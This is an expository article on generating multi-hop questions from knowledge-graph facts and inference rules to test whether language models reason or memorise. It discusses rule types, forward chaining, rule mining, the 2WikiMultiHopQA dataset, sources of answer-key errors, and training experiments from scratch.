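# Questions Generated by Inference Rules as Tests of Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models

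## Stated facts, derived facts and what a right answer can mean

Questions generated by inference rules test whether a language model can reason or only remember. A language model learns many facts from the large body of text it is trained on. If it answers that Kyoto is in Japan, that shows little about its reasoning, because the training text states this fact, or something close to it, many times. A test of reasoning needs questions whose answers the training text does not state. A program can produce them in bulk by taking known facts, applying a rule such as "if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C", and asking about the conclusion. A right answer to such a question cannot be a remembered sentence, and it may be evidence of reasoning.

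How good that evidence is depends on what the training text lacks and on what else could have produced the answer. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) stated this problem early and clearly in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, pointing out that previous tests could not show whether a model had inferred a fact or seen it in training.

### A small example

Researchers in this field usually write a fact as a triple: (subject, relation, object). Take three of them, about a temple in Kyoto:

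- (Kinkaku-ji, located in, Kyoto)
- (Kyoto, located in, Japan)
- (Japan, located in, Asia)

An inference rule is a pattern for deriving a new fact from one or more given facts. "Located in" follows the rule of transitivity: if A is located in B, and B is located in C, then A is located in C. From the premises (Kinkaku-ji, located in, Kyoto) and (Kyoto, located in, Japan), the rule yields the derived fact (Kinkaku-ji, located in, Japan). It also yields (Kyoto, located in, Asia). A second round, applied to the longer list, adds (Kinkaku-ji, located in, Asia), and a third round adds nothing. The six facts now on the list are the deductive closure of the original three, which consists of those three facts and everything that can be derived from them by applying the rule repeatedly.

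Each given fact used to reach an answer counts as one hop. Getting from Kinkaku-ji to Japan takes two hops, and getting to Asia takes three. An example of a two-hop question is "In which country is the city where Kinkaku-ji stands?" Kinkaku-ji, which appears in the question, is the head entity, and Japan is the answer entity. Kyoto is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

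The two facts can involve different relations. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The song is the head, Stevie Wonder is the bridge, and his mother, Lula, is the answer. They treat a relation as a function r that maps an entity to exactly one other, and write the whole question as r₂(r₁(e₁)). They use only relations that have a single object or one object that is much better known than the others. Without that restriction, a question could have several right answers, since a singer has many songs, for example, and it would be unclear which to mark as correct.

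### The common rules

Only a few rules are in use. Kassner and colleagues studied six, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used an overlapping set of five in *Drowzee*, a system that generates questions from Wikipedia data to find factual errors made by models. The table lists the recurring rules, with examples mostly from these two works. The letters e, f and g stand for entities, a and b for attributes, and r, s and t for relations; ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "licenses".

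| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (e, r, f) ⇒ (f, r, e) | Barack is married to Michelle, so Michelle is married to Barack |
| Inversion | (e, r, f) ⇒ (f, s, e) | Richard Brautigan is an influence on Haruki Murakami, so Murakami has Brautigan as an influence |
| Implication | (e, r, a) ⇒ (e, s, b) | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has a neocortex |
| Negation | (e, r, a) ⇒ (e, not r, b), with b the opposite of a | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small |
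| Transitivity | (e, r, f) ∧ (f, r, g) ⇒ (e, r, g) | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails |
| Composition | (e, r, f) ∧ (f, s, g) ⇒ (e, t, g) | Ann is the sister of Bob and Bob is the father of Carl, so Ann is the aunt of Carl |

Transitivity is composition with a single relation, so setting r = s = t in the last row gives the row above it. A transitive rule's conclusion has the same relation as its premises and can serve as a premise for another step, so a ranking of animals by speed gives chains as long as the ranking. Composing two different relations usually produces a third, which may have a name, such as "aunt of", or none. English has no word for Lula's relation to "Superstition", so the question has to spell out "the mother of the singer of", which gives the model the steps to follow. A question about leopards and snails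 does not list the steps, so the model must know that "faster than" is transitive.

Each inference rule is sound only for relations that have the matching property. For example, a symmetry rule works for marriage but not for love. A generator that applies a rule to other relations will mark correct answers as errors.

### Three senses of "absent"

"The answer is not in the training text" can mean three different things.

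In the mildest sense, only the conclusion is missing from the training text. The text says in one place that Kinkaku-ji is in Kyoto and in another that Kyoto is in Japan, but never says that Kinkaku-ji is in Japan. This case comes closest to what people want from a model in ordinary use, but it is the hardest to verify. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note how difficult it is to filter documents at the scale of a full training corpus. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on text of known content. Kassner and colleagues did this by putting all the premises and nine tenths of the derived facts into the training text and testing on the remaining tenth. Another option is to ask for combinations so odd that nobody is likely to have written them down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop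 latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium.

In a stricter sense, the premises are also missing from the original training, and the experimenter supplies them later. This can be done through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, or in the prompt. In one question, Balesni and colleagues supply only one of the two premises. They fine-tune a model on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then ask who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model has to know who created Python from its original training. When every premise is in the prompt, as in the birth-year questions of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the model needs no stored knowledge of the people, and the question tests only whether it can find and combine the statements.

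Finally, the entities themselves may be invented. Balesni and colleagues made up couples such as Russ and Hay, with Hay born in a city called Showing. Kassner and colleagues used artificial strings in place of words. With late premises, a model could still guess a new fact about a real person from everything else the text says about that person, and inventing the entities removes this possibility. However, facts about made-up people that a model has learned only in fine-tuning may not behave like facts it learned in its main training. The senses also overlap, since Kassner and colleagues invented their strings but included the premises in the training text.

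### Latent and explicit reasoning

A model can combine facts in the text it writes or in its internal computation. In explicit reasoning, also called chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, formally defines this as producing written steps y₁ to y_T from a question x, then drawing the answer from a distribution that depends on both x and those steps. In latent reasoning, the intermediate results exist only as activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model that reasons explicitly writes that the performer is John Lennon before answering "Yoko Ono", while a model that reasons latently writes only the answer.

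Whether a model writes out its steps matters a great deal for generated questions, because writing down the bridge entity turns a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. A model can also combine written and unwritten reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that manages two hops within each written step could in principle reason twice as deep in the same number of steps. The review *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes that written steps often help but are often an imperfect report of the process that produced the answer. Experimenters who want to see whether a model combines stored facts therefore tend to forbid written steps.

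Under that prohibition, older models did badly and recent ones do much better. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 9.7%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% with the help of meaningless filler text after the question. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes another big improvement. Its author had only just made up many of the questions used.

### What a right answer leaves open

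The temple question is a poor test. Any guidebook to Kinkaku-ji mentions Japan, so the training text probably states the conclusion in other words. Kassner and colleagues met this problem when they tested whether BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained on ordinary text, could invert "is the capital of". The answers were right and consistent in 59 cases, with one inconsistency. But a Google search gave 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta", and they saw no way to tell whether the models had inferred the answers or memorized them. This problem is worst for rules with one premise, because the conclusion is often little more than a paraphrase of the premise. Li and colleagues remark that symmetry adds no new knowledge on its own.

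Even where no sentence states the conclusion, the head and answer entities may appear together often enough for a model to associate them. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) counted how often the first subject and the final answer of each of 3,000 multi-hop items co-occur in Wikipedia and in a sample of Dolma, a public training corpus. Some pairs had strong links, while others, such as Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, had almost none. A high count proves that a shortcut was available, but not that the model used it. The wording of a question can also create a shortcut. Greenblatt avoids phrases like "17th US president", which are so common as labels for one man that a question written with two hops is closer to one hop in practice.

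A model can also answer correctly by luck. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, and a third of the birth-year questions in *Physics of Language Models*. Open questions can also be guessed if one answer is much more common than the others. Greenblatt chose templates with enough different answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and took the same care with the intermediate values.

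A model may also apply a rule far too widely. Kassner and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of symmetric and random relations, and it completed the held-out reversals of symmetric facts with 98% accuracy. It did much the same for the random relations, where nothing supported the reversal, though they conceded that the training text had contained no evidence against symmetry. The model had not learned which relations are symmetric, even though its score on the symmetric facts suggested that it had.

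The hardest alternative to classify is that the model has stored the facts in a form that makes the inference unnecessary. In the usual picture, memory is a lookup table. Each entity u has a vector Φ(u), a matrix W holds the associations, and the score Φ(v)ᵀWΦ(u) is high only if u and v appeared together in training. To reach an entity ℓ hops away, the model must repeat the lookup ℓ times. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training had instead arranged the vectors so that the plain product Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v) reflected how many hops separate two entities, even for pairs that never occurred together. The test used a graph of many separate paths running out from one root. The model memorised the single links and was trained on complete paths to some of the endpoints, and it could then give the path to endpoints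 whose full path it had never seen. A task that appears to need ℓ inferences then takes approximately one step of navigation. The paper counts this as implicit reasoning, which seems fair because the model has put together information that no training example contains. However, it is not the rule-by-rule derivation that the question's author had in mind, and the evidence so far comes only from symbolic tasks.

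These explanations can be true at the same time. Yang and colleagues expect a model to use several pathways to produce a single answer, from matching words that occur together to genuine multi-hop reasoning.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model may get a multi-step question wrong only because it lacks one of the premises. Even a fact that appears in the training text may not be learned. Kassner and colleagues found that a scaled-down BERT learned almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times in training, but reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on those that appeared 100 times. The usual remedy is to test each fact separately and count only the multi-step questions for which the model gets every fact right. The measure called composability is based on this idea.

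The model may instead have learned both premises but not the rule. In Kassner and colleagues' composition experiment, the relations were meaningless strings, so BERT had to learn from examples that r followed by s gives t. It memorised the training facts but got almost none of the held-out conclusions right. That result alone does not show whether BERT failed to learn the rule or learned it but could not apply it.

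Asking the same question with and without written steps helps to separate missing premises from a failure to combine them. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented couples and birthplaces. The models recalled the single facts and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they could not. They therefore had the premises and could follow the rule, but failed to combine the facts inside the network.

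Experiments on small models suggest how a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on random facts and on two-hop examples built from only some of those facts. The network answered new two-hop questions when the second fact had been used in those examples, but failed when it had seen the second fact only on its own. The lower layers still found the bridge entity, but the upper layers had mostly learned to pass a finished answer to the output and did not perform the second lookup. A model can also lose the skill after learning it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) report a network whose two-hop accuracy rises and then declines as training continues. It still recalls both facts, but fails at the second hop.

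A model may also fail to combine two facts because of how the experiment was set up. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts, and the models performed at chance when they had to combine them. The same fine-tuning worked when both facts appeared in one training document, or when one of them was a real fact from the original training. Balesni and colleagues call such errors "spurious failures" and warn against treating them as limits on what language models can do.

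## How a generator turns facts and rules into questions

Generated questions don't need a handwritten answer key, because the program derives each answer and can record which facts it used. The program can be very short. Most of the work is making sure that its answers are right and that nobody can reach them without the inference.

### The procedure

Most generators take their facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database of triples. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, covers subjects such as people, places and films. YAGO and DBpedia cover similar subjects, but programs extract their facts largely from Wikipedia. WordNet is a dictionary database that arranges the senses of English words in a hierarchy, with "dog" under "animal" and "animal" under "living thing". The facts can also be fictional, as in one of the three graphs in *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026), which describes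 a family of 159 people over six generations.

The rules come either from a person who writes them down or from a program that looks for patterns in the facts. A generator applies them by forward chaining, which Lan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Reasoning via Jointly Modeling Knowledge Graphs and Soft Rules*, describe as a repeated cycle. In each cycle, the program compares the facts on its list with the premises of every rule, draws the conclusions that the facts allow, and adds any that are not yet on the list. When a cycle adds nothing, the list is the deductive closure. The whole procedure looks like this:

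```
given = facts from the source
known = given, each fact with itself as its only premise

repeat:
    new = empty list
    for each rule, and each group of facts in known that fits its premises:
        c = the conclusion
        if c is not in known or new:
            add c to new, with all the given facts behind it
    add new to known
until new is empty

for each fact (s, r, o) in known but not in given:
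    if known has no other answer to "s, r, ?":
        question = template for r, filled in with s
        save question, answer o, and the given facts behind it
```

The second loop skips every conclusion that the source already states. A language model may still have read the remaining conclusions elsewhere, since a database holds only a small part of what people have written. Some studies therefore search a training corpus for documents that mention both entities.

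The uniqueness check works for a relation such as "maternal grandfather", because each person has only one. With a transitive relation it would reject nearly every question, because a question like "What is slower than a leopard?" has many right answers. For these relations, the generator names both entities and writes either a yes-or-no question or one about which of the two is faster. If the derived relation has no name, the template spells out both steps.

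The saved premises serve as a reference for grading the reasoning rather than the answer. A grader can use them to count hops, test each fact separately, or, as Drowzee does, compare them with the steps a model writes out.

Templates produce stiff questions, and some newer generators have a language model write the wording. *KNIGHT* (2026) gives a model a path through a knowledge graph, with descriptions of the entities on it, and asks for a multiple-choice question that requires reasoning along the path. *StressEval* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which supplies one set of triples plus some "missing knowledge" and forbids questions that can be answered using the first set alone or through shortcut paths. A language model may not follow these instructions.

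*Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* pairs each question with a small logic program that computes the answer. It then deletes the program's conditions one at a time and discards the question if any deletion leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a question asks for Ann's cousins who live in Kyoto, and all of Ann's cousins live there. A model could answer correctly without using the Kyoto condition, so the question doesn't test whether the model can apply it. The generator also computes every answer a second time with a separate query in another language, and the two results must agree. This catches programming mistakes, but not a false fact or a bad rule that both computations share.

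### How many questions a rule yields

A program might be given only nine facts about ten animals ranked by speed, each comparing two neighbours: the first is faster than the second, the second is faster than the third, and so on. Ten animals make 45 pairs, so transitivity adds 36 derived facts. Eight of these compare animals two places apart and need two premises. Seven need three premises, six need four, and so on down to the one fact comparing the first and last animals, which needs all nine. For n ranked items, the number of derived facts is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

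Forward chaining finds them in fewer cycles than one might expect, because each cycle can join two conclusions from earlier cycles:

| Cycle | Premises behind each new fact | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |

The cycle in which a fact appears is a poor measure of how many hops it takes to derive the fact, so a generator has to count the premises to sort questions by hops.

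The number of premises can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. The only nine-premise question compares the fastest animal with the slowest. A model can answer it from training text that describes cheetahs as very fast and snails as very slow, without any information about the eight animals in between. A question about two animals three places apart in the middle of the ranking may well be harder.

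The number of links in a closure depends on the shape of the data as well as the number of entities. In *A Critical Examination of RESCAL for Completion of Knowledge Bases*, Rastogi and Van Durme (2016) computed the closure of a tree in which every entity above the bottom row has two children. With 2,047 entities, the tree has 2,046 links and its closure has 18,434. If the same number of entities formed a single chain, the closure would have more than two million. Real hierarchies are closer to the tree. Rastogi and Van Durme found 16,489 links among everything that WordNet places under "living thing", and 128,241 in the closure.

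One rule and one branch of a dictionary thus yield 111,752 derived facts, but many of them are of little use as questions. The closure links each of the 16,255 entries under "living thing" to "living thing" itself, so about one link in eight establishes only that something is alive. A generator that samples evenly from a closure will pick many of these links, so it needs a limit on how often the same answer can appear.

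### Mining rules from the facts

Writing rules by hand is practical for family relations but slow for a database with hundreds of relations. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) describes a program of the same name that finds rules automatically. It starts with only a conclusion, such as "x speaks y", and adds one premise at a time. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024), AMIE first adds "z has official language y", which introduces a new unknown, z. It then adds "x has nationality z", which links z to x. Every letter now appears at least twice, so the rule is complete and AMIE can output it. It means that people speak the official language of their country. By default, AMIE considers rules of up to three statements, including the conclusion, and drops any candidate that accounts for less than 1% of the known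 facts about the relation in its conclusion. On a version of YAGO with 948,000 facts, it returned 138 rules in under four minutes.

Few mined rules hold without exception, so AMIE scores them. The support of a rule is the number of pairs (x, y) for which the database contains both the premises and the conclusion. Confidence compares this with the number of times the rule could have applied:

confidence = support / number of pairs (x, y) for which the database contains the premises

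Suppose the rule is that people are citizens of the country they were born in, and the database has a country of birth for 100 people. For 60 of them it lists citizenship of that country, for 15 it lists only some other citizenship, and for 25 it lists none. The support is 60 and the confidence is 60/100, or 0.6.

This calculation counts the 25 people with no listed citizenship as counterexamples because it makes the closed-world assumption, that any fact missing from the database is false. Knowledge graphs have many gaps, so people who work with them usually make the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact is unknown. But that leaves no counterexamples, and so no way to score a rule. Galárraga and colleagues compromise with the partial completeness assumption. They assume that if the database lists any citizenship for a person, it lists all of that person's citizenships, and they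 exclude people with none listed. Without those 25 people, the confidence is 60/75, or 0.8.

The compromise suits relations with one value, such as place of birth, better than those that can have several, such as languages spoken. Ławrynowicz and colleagues point out that if a database lists only French for Emmanuel Macron, the correct conclusion that he speaks English would count against the rule that produced it.

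### 2WikiMultiHopQA

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of such a generator. Its dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, combines triples from Wikidata with the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. The dataset tests reading by giving a model a question and ten paragraphs in which it has to find the answer.

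Two of its four question types join a pair of facts through a bridge entity. An inference question applies a rule to the pair. For example, the program uses (Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln) and (Nancy Hanks Lincoln, father, James Hanks) to derive that James Hanks is Lincoln's maternal grandfather, and asks "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" A compositional question joins two facts whose combined relation has no name, so it states both relations, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" The inference question is shorter and more natural, but answering it requires knowing what a maternal grandfather is. The other two types compare entities, such as by asking which of two people was born first.

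Ho and colleagues started with the rules AMIE produced, checked them by hand and adapted them to Wikidata's relations, which left 28. Twenty-four are about family, such as "the mother of a spouse is a mother-in-law". The other four link doctoral students and advisors to universities and fields of work.

The program makes sure that a question needs two paragraphs by checking which names appear in each. For example, Dambar Shah, king of Gorkha, was the father of Krishna Shah and the grandfather of Rudra Shah, and the question is "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?" The paragraph about Dambar must mention Krishna to connect the two paragraphs. The paragraph about Krishna must mention Rudra, because the model takes its answer from the text. Dambar's paragraph must not mention Rudra, and Krishna's must not mention Dambar. The program then adds eight other paragraphs that resemble the question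 and shuffles all ten.

These conditions eliminated some obvious rules. Ho and colleagues had 50 candidate relations, including nationality, which was derived from a person's place of birth and the country it lies in. Nationality rarely passed because the summary of an article about a person usually states it directly. Other questions were dropped because they had several answers. Only 7,478 of the dataset's 192,606 questions, just under 4%, are inference questions, compared with 86,979 compositional ones.

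To test whether the questions really need both paragraphs, Ho and colleagues used a version of BERT designed to answer from a single paragraph. It scored 55.9 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, an older set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia. They concluded that many of their questions require multi-hop reasoning, and the comparison does suggest that theirs have fewer shortcuts. But 55.9 is a high score for a model that isn't supposed to be able to combine information from different paragraphs. More worryingly, when they ran a single-hop model over all the data before dividing it up, it solved 154,878 questions, or 80% of the total. They put these in the training set and took the test questions from the rest. Keeping names out of the wrong paragraphs evidently left plenty of other ways to find the answer, and the test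 set is as hard as it is partly because this second filter removed the easy questions.

The saved derivations also made it possible to check the steps behind a model's answer. Ho and colleagues trained a baseline model to give both the answer and the triples that lead to it. On inference questions, its answer was exactly right 41.1% of the time, but its list of triples was never completely right. On compositional questions, the figures were 50.4% and 2.6%. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, since a person can have several names in Wikidata and the answer key accepts only one. Even so, graduate students who did the same task on 100 questions of all types got the full list right 58% of the time on average, far more often than the model. Most of the model's right answers came without a correct list of the triples that lead to them.

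These checks cover only the paragraphs that the model receives, not the text it was trained on. Training text usually includes Wikipedia, and many other pages discuss Lincoln's ancestors, so a model might name James Hanks without reading either paragraph. This was a minor concern for a small model in 2020, but a current model could answer a 2WikiMultiHopQA question correctly from memory, from reading or from both, and the dataset alone is not enough to tell which.

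### What makes an answer key wrong

Errors in the generator's answers penalize models that reason well and reward models that make the same mistakes. Mined rules are the most obvious source of such errors. Galárraga and colleagues tested how well AMIE and its rules found new facts by running AMIE on an old version of YAGO and checking the conclusions that were not already in the database, using a newer version and samples from Wikipedia. Only 30% to 40% were correct. A question generator needs exactly these unrecorded conclusions, so one that relied on mined rules would produce wrong answers more often than right ones.

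A rule with a high confidence score can still produce mostly false conclusions. *RDF2Rules* (Wang and Li, 2015) discusses a rule that AMIE had found: if a person lives in a place, and the place is located in a region, the person is a politician of that region. Its confidence under partial completeness was 85%, yet only 13% of its new conclusions were correct. The score counts only people for whom the database lists some political office. The rule does well for them but fails for nearly everyone else, because they are not politicians.

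Chaining rules compounds errors. If each application of a rule is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a conclusion that takes eight applications is right only 43% of the time. For this reason, when their rules have exceptions, Lan and colleagues run forward chaining one cycle at a time and filter out doubtful conclusions before the next cycle.

Checking rules by hand removes the absurd ones, but some that remain have exceptions. Under one of the 28 rules in 2WikiMultiHopQA, the mother of a man's child is his wife. Under another, a person studied where their doctoral advisor works, which fails if the advisor has worked at several universities. Ho and colleagues therefore looked up each conclusion in Wikidata before using it. This lookup is sensible for a reading test, but it would defeat the purpose of testing whether a model can infer something it has never read, because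 a conclusion already in Wikidata is more likely to be in the training text too. Rules that are true by definition, such as "a father's father is a grandfather", work better for that kind of test because they need no confirmation.

Some relations look transitive but are not. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies*, collected examples from Probase, a hierarchy of concepts that a program extracted from web pages. Einstein is a scientist and scientist is a profession, but Einstein is not a profession. The first "is a" puts a person in a group, while the second describes the group. A water tank is a tank and a tank is a military vehicle, but a water tank is not a military vehicle, because "tank" has two meanings. WordNet avoids this by giving each meaning its own entry, but Liang and colleagues doubt that this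 always works. In their example, a car seat is a kind of chair and a chair is a piece of furniture, yet a car seat is not furniture, and it is hard to say which two meanings of "chair" are involved.

The text itself is little help in telling good chains from bad ones. In Probase, more than four billion pairs that transitivity would link never occur together as an item and its category, either because the link is false or because nobody wrote it down. Bad chains can still supply useful questions, such as "Is a water tank a military vehicle?" The answer is definitely "no", and a model that always applies transitivity will get it wrong.

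Even a perfect rule gives false conclusions from false facts, and computing the closure can turn one false fact into many. In the ranking of ten animals, 24 of the 36 derived facts depend on the link between the fifth and the sixth. Large databases contain many wrong links. Wikidata lists pairs of classes that should have no members in common, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object". *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) counted about 10 million cases in which something belonged to both classes of a listed pair, including more than two million for "abstract entity" and "concrete object" alone. Members of a class also belong to every class above it, so a single mistake near the top of the hierarchy can account for thousands of cases.

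A question may also have more right answers than the key allows. If a man's three children all have children, "Who is his grandchild?" has several right answers. Ho and colleagues kept only relations for which Wikidata lists one value, which is the main reason they produced so few inference questions. Ambiguous wording causes the same problem, as when a question about the members of a group might or might not include members of its subgroups. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) describes a generator that guards against this by running each plausible reading of a question as a separate query. If the answers differ, the wording must specify the intended reading, or the generator drops the question.

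Both remedies rely on the database being complete. When Wikidata lists one child for a person, that may be the only child or the only one anybody has entered. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that Wikidata had a father for only 2% of the people in it, YAGO had an average of 0.02 children per person, and DBpedia had six of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize. A question that appears to have one right answer in such a database may have several in the world, and a model that gives one of the others will be marked wrong.

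Questions with the answer "no" are the riskiest to generate, but a generator needs them because a model that always says "yes" would otherwise get full marks. Picking two entities at random and checking that the database has no link between them again relies on the closed-world assumption, so a true fact missing from the database would be treated as false. Most databases of this kind have no way to record that something is false. YAGO can record that Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama, but not that he has never been married to anyone else. Assuming partial completeness can also produce wrong answers. If a database lists only one of Obama's two daughters, the assumption makes "no" the answer to a question about the other.

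There are safer ways to generate questions whose answer is "no". If a relation allows only one value, any other value is wrong, so a person born in Kyoto was not born in Osaka. If a relation runs in only one direction, the reverse of a true fact is false, so swapping the two names in each of the 36 derived facts about the ten animals gives 36 questions whose answer is "no". The generator can also invent the whole world, as the benchmark PhantomWiki does with its fictional people. The program then has every fact, so any missing fact is false.

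## Models trained from scratch on text that omits the answers

Experimenters who invent a world decide which facts are true in it. Some also write all the text that a model is trained on, so they control which facts the text states. If the premises of a question come from a model's original training text, this is the only way to be certain that the text never states the conclusion.

In an artificial corpus, each fact usually has only one form, such as a row of three symbols, so a program can check for a conclusion with a single lookup. Searching an existing corpus gives less certainty, because the search can miss a fact that appears in a table, in another language, or in a sentence that mentions "the country's capital" long after naming the country. Most developers also keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot search it.

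Researchers can be certain only that the text does not state the answers. An artificial corpus can still contain regularities that let a model answer correctly without using the rule, and such regularities appeared in the earliest of these experiments.

### Six rules, six corpora

Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on artificial corpora, one for each of six rules. The vocabulary consisted of 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes, all meaningless strings. Half of the relations followed the rule of the corpus, and the other half appeared only in random facts. They generated 800 instances of the rule for each relation or group of relations they picked, choosing the entities at random.

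The experimenters tested BERT on the held-out tenth of the derived facts by giving it each fact's subject and relation and having it fill in the object. For a question with m right answers, the score was the share of BERT's top m guesses that were right.

| Rule | Premises | Precision on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (two relations mean the same, like "can" and "is able to") | 1 | 98% |
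| Symmetry | 1 | 98% |
| Inversion | 1 | 87% |
| Implication | 1 | 81% |
| Negation | 1 | 21% |
| Composition | 2 | 0.01% |

BERT memorised the premises, with precision above 99.9% for every rule on the facts in the training text. It appeared to have learned four of the one-premise rules but nothing about composition.

BERT did badly on negation because it had so many opposites to learn. To get from "Jupiter is big" to "Jupiter is not small", a model has to know that "big" and "small" are opposites, and the corpus had 1,000 attributes to pair up. With only 125 attributes, precision rose to 91%. Even then, BERT had learned which attributes occur together but not the meaning of "not". When Kassner and colleagues added attributes that had no opposites, it accepted both a fact and its negation in 38% of cases.

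### Composition with groups of entities

Kassner and colleagues suspected that composition failed because random facts have so little structure. In a second version, they sorted the entities into groups of ten and defined the relations between whole groups. For example, if every plane is faster than every car and every car is faster than every bike, then every plane is faster than every bike. An extra relation, "same group", marked which entities belonged together. Precision on the held-out facts now peaked at 76%, and they concluded that two-hop rules are learnable if the entities and relations have a rich enough structure.

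A simpler explanation is that BERT could fill in the held-out facts from similar derived facts, without using the cars at all. Two groups of ten give 100 derived facts, and about 90 of them were in the training text. For a held-out fact about one plane and one bike, the training text therefore included the facts that this plane is faster than most of the other bikes and that most of the other planes are faster than this bike. Another experiment in the same paper makes this explanation more plausible. A small BERT perfectly memorised facts that fitted a group's pattern after they appeared once in the text, but got only about 80% of the exceptions right. Separating the two explanations would require withholding all 100 derived facts for some pairs of groups, so that only the premises could supply the answer.

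### Testing where the rule does not hold

The high scores have a similar weakness. A program that swapped the subject and object of every stored fact would score 100% on the held-out symmetric facts. BERT behaved much like this program, reversing the random relations as well as the symmetric ones.

Kassner and colleagues added a new set of relations to give BERT evidence against symmetry. In these, if an entity e had the relation to f, then f had it to some entity g other than e, and never to e itself. BERT memorised these facts as well, but it recognised only 15% of the held-out ones as non-symmetric and treated the rest as symmetric.

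BERT did no better on inversion. Suppose s and t are inverse relations, like "influenced" and "was influenced by". From (e, s, f), BERT predicted the correct (f, t, e), but it could also predict the incorrect (e, t, f) and (f, s, e). When Kassner and colleagues added two facts for every inverse pair as evidence that neither relation was symmetric, precision on the held-out facts fell from 87% to 17%.

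Held-out accuracy without negative cases therefore does not show that a model has learned a rule, only that its guesses agree with the rule where the rule holds. A proper test also needs relations that do not follow the rule, and training text with enough evidence to distinguish them from those that do. Kassner and colleagues count equivalence and implication as learned, but they ran no such control on either, so the same doubt applies to both scores.

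They thought more data might help, for instance millions of occurrences of each relation. They also pointed out that most English verbs are not symmetric, so a human reader who meets a new relation probably assumes it cannot be reversed. BERT, by contrast, treated new relations as reversible from the start, or at least learned to do so very easily.

### The same rules in ordinary text

The controls help to interpret a further test by Kassner and colleagues, who used versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on ordinary text. Besides capitals, they asked about borders, opposites and sizes. For "shares borders with", the models gave 152 answers that were correct and consistent with symmetry, and two that were inconsistent. They did much worse when comparing the sizes of countries, giving 99 inconsistent answers and 54 consistent ones, of which only 23 were correct. One model completed sentences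 to state both that Brazil was smaller than Russia and that Russia was smaller than Brazil.

An encyclopedia article about a country gives its capital and its neighbours, but doesn't list every smaller country. So the models did well where somebody had probably written the conclusion down, and badly where they would have had to infer it. This pattern fits memorisation better than inference, but doesn't prove memorisation, since size comparisons may be harder for other reasons.

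The results for "is the opposite of" fell in between, with 179 consistent answers and 71 inconsistent ones. A negative control was easy to find for this relation. When asked what "high" is the same as, the models answered "low". They had learned to associate the two words, which is enough to answer a question about opposites correctly.

### Training long past memorisation

Composition looked much more learnable in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) than it had four years earlier. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style network on a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. Their questions named both relations, which made them easier in one respect than Kassner and colleagues' questions, where BERT had to work out what the derived relation meant.

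In the training text, 95% of the facts served as premises of derived facts. The other 5%, called isolated facts here, were stated but never used as premises. One test used new combinations of facts from the first group, and a harder test used combinations of two isolated facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had memorised more than 99% of its training text, but its accuracy on new combinations of used facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and that accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps as the memorising had taken. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Accuracy on the isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

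How soon the jump came depended on one ratio:

φ = derived facts in the training text / used facts

In the run just described, φ was 7.2, so the text contained 273,600 derived facts for the 38,000 facts used to derive them. With φ at 18, the network answered 96.7% of the new combinations before it had finished memorising. Adding entities while keeping φ the same did not change this pattern, so it depended on that ratio, not on the amount of text.

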